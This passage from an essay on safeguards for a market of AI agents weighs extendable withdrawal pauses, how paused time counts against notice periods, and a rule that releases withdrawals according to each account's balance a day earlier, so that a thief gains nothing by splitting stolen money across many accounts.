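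The pause therefore needs to be extendable. A program could start it, because software can react quickly to a warning sign. Extending it takes judgement, so a committee could add a few days if enough members signed. As with a rollup's pause, a few members should be able to end an extension, and the number of extensions should be limited.

Time spent paused also should not count toward the notice before a change. L2BEAT subtracts the longest pause from the notice, but a contract could instead count only the time when withdrawals are open. This rule would have protected the owners in the example from an operator who closed withdrawals on the first day and waited out the week. But it would also let anyone who could pause repeatedly delay a legitimate repair, so the cooldown matters here too.

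### Small exits at once, large ones later

Another option is to pay small withdrawals immediately and delay large ones, so that most owners can leave while overseers check the large withdrawals for theft. Suppose each account in the pool can withdraw $1,000 at once and has to wait a day for more. But a thief with $956,000 can avoid the wait by spreading the money over 957 accounts. Creating accounts costs almost nothing, and one operator can already run many x402 wallets.

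Limiting each person instead of each account would prevent this, but the market would have to know who everyone is. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique human, including iris scans and networks of people who vouch for one another. Such checks could be reasonable for a market that distributes public money, but they are a heavy requirement for someone whose agent buys weather data for a cent.

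A market could instead look at how long the money has been in the account. Stolen money is nearly always recent. If a person's balance a day ago was Y, she has withdrawn W since then and she now has N, she could take out immediately

the smaller of N and Y − W

and the rest a day later. An owner who had $800 yesterday and has since earned $300 could withdraw $800 now and $300 tomorrow. A thief who had nothing yesterday could withdraw nothing today, however many accounts he used. To get the money out sooner, he would need to have had a similar sum in the market the day before, and to leave that much behind. Plasma's exit queue, which paid the money that had gone longest without moving first, used a related idea.

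This rule would inconvenience new depositors and agents that earn most of their money in a day, and no market of agents appears to have tried it. One day may also be too short. Arbitrum's council took more than two days to freeze the KelpDAO money, so overseers would need to act faster or the wait would have to be longer. A longer wait would give owners less time to decide before a harmful change takes effect. With seven days' notice, a three-day wait would leave an owner with recent earnings four days to decide, less whatever time the bridge needs.
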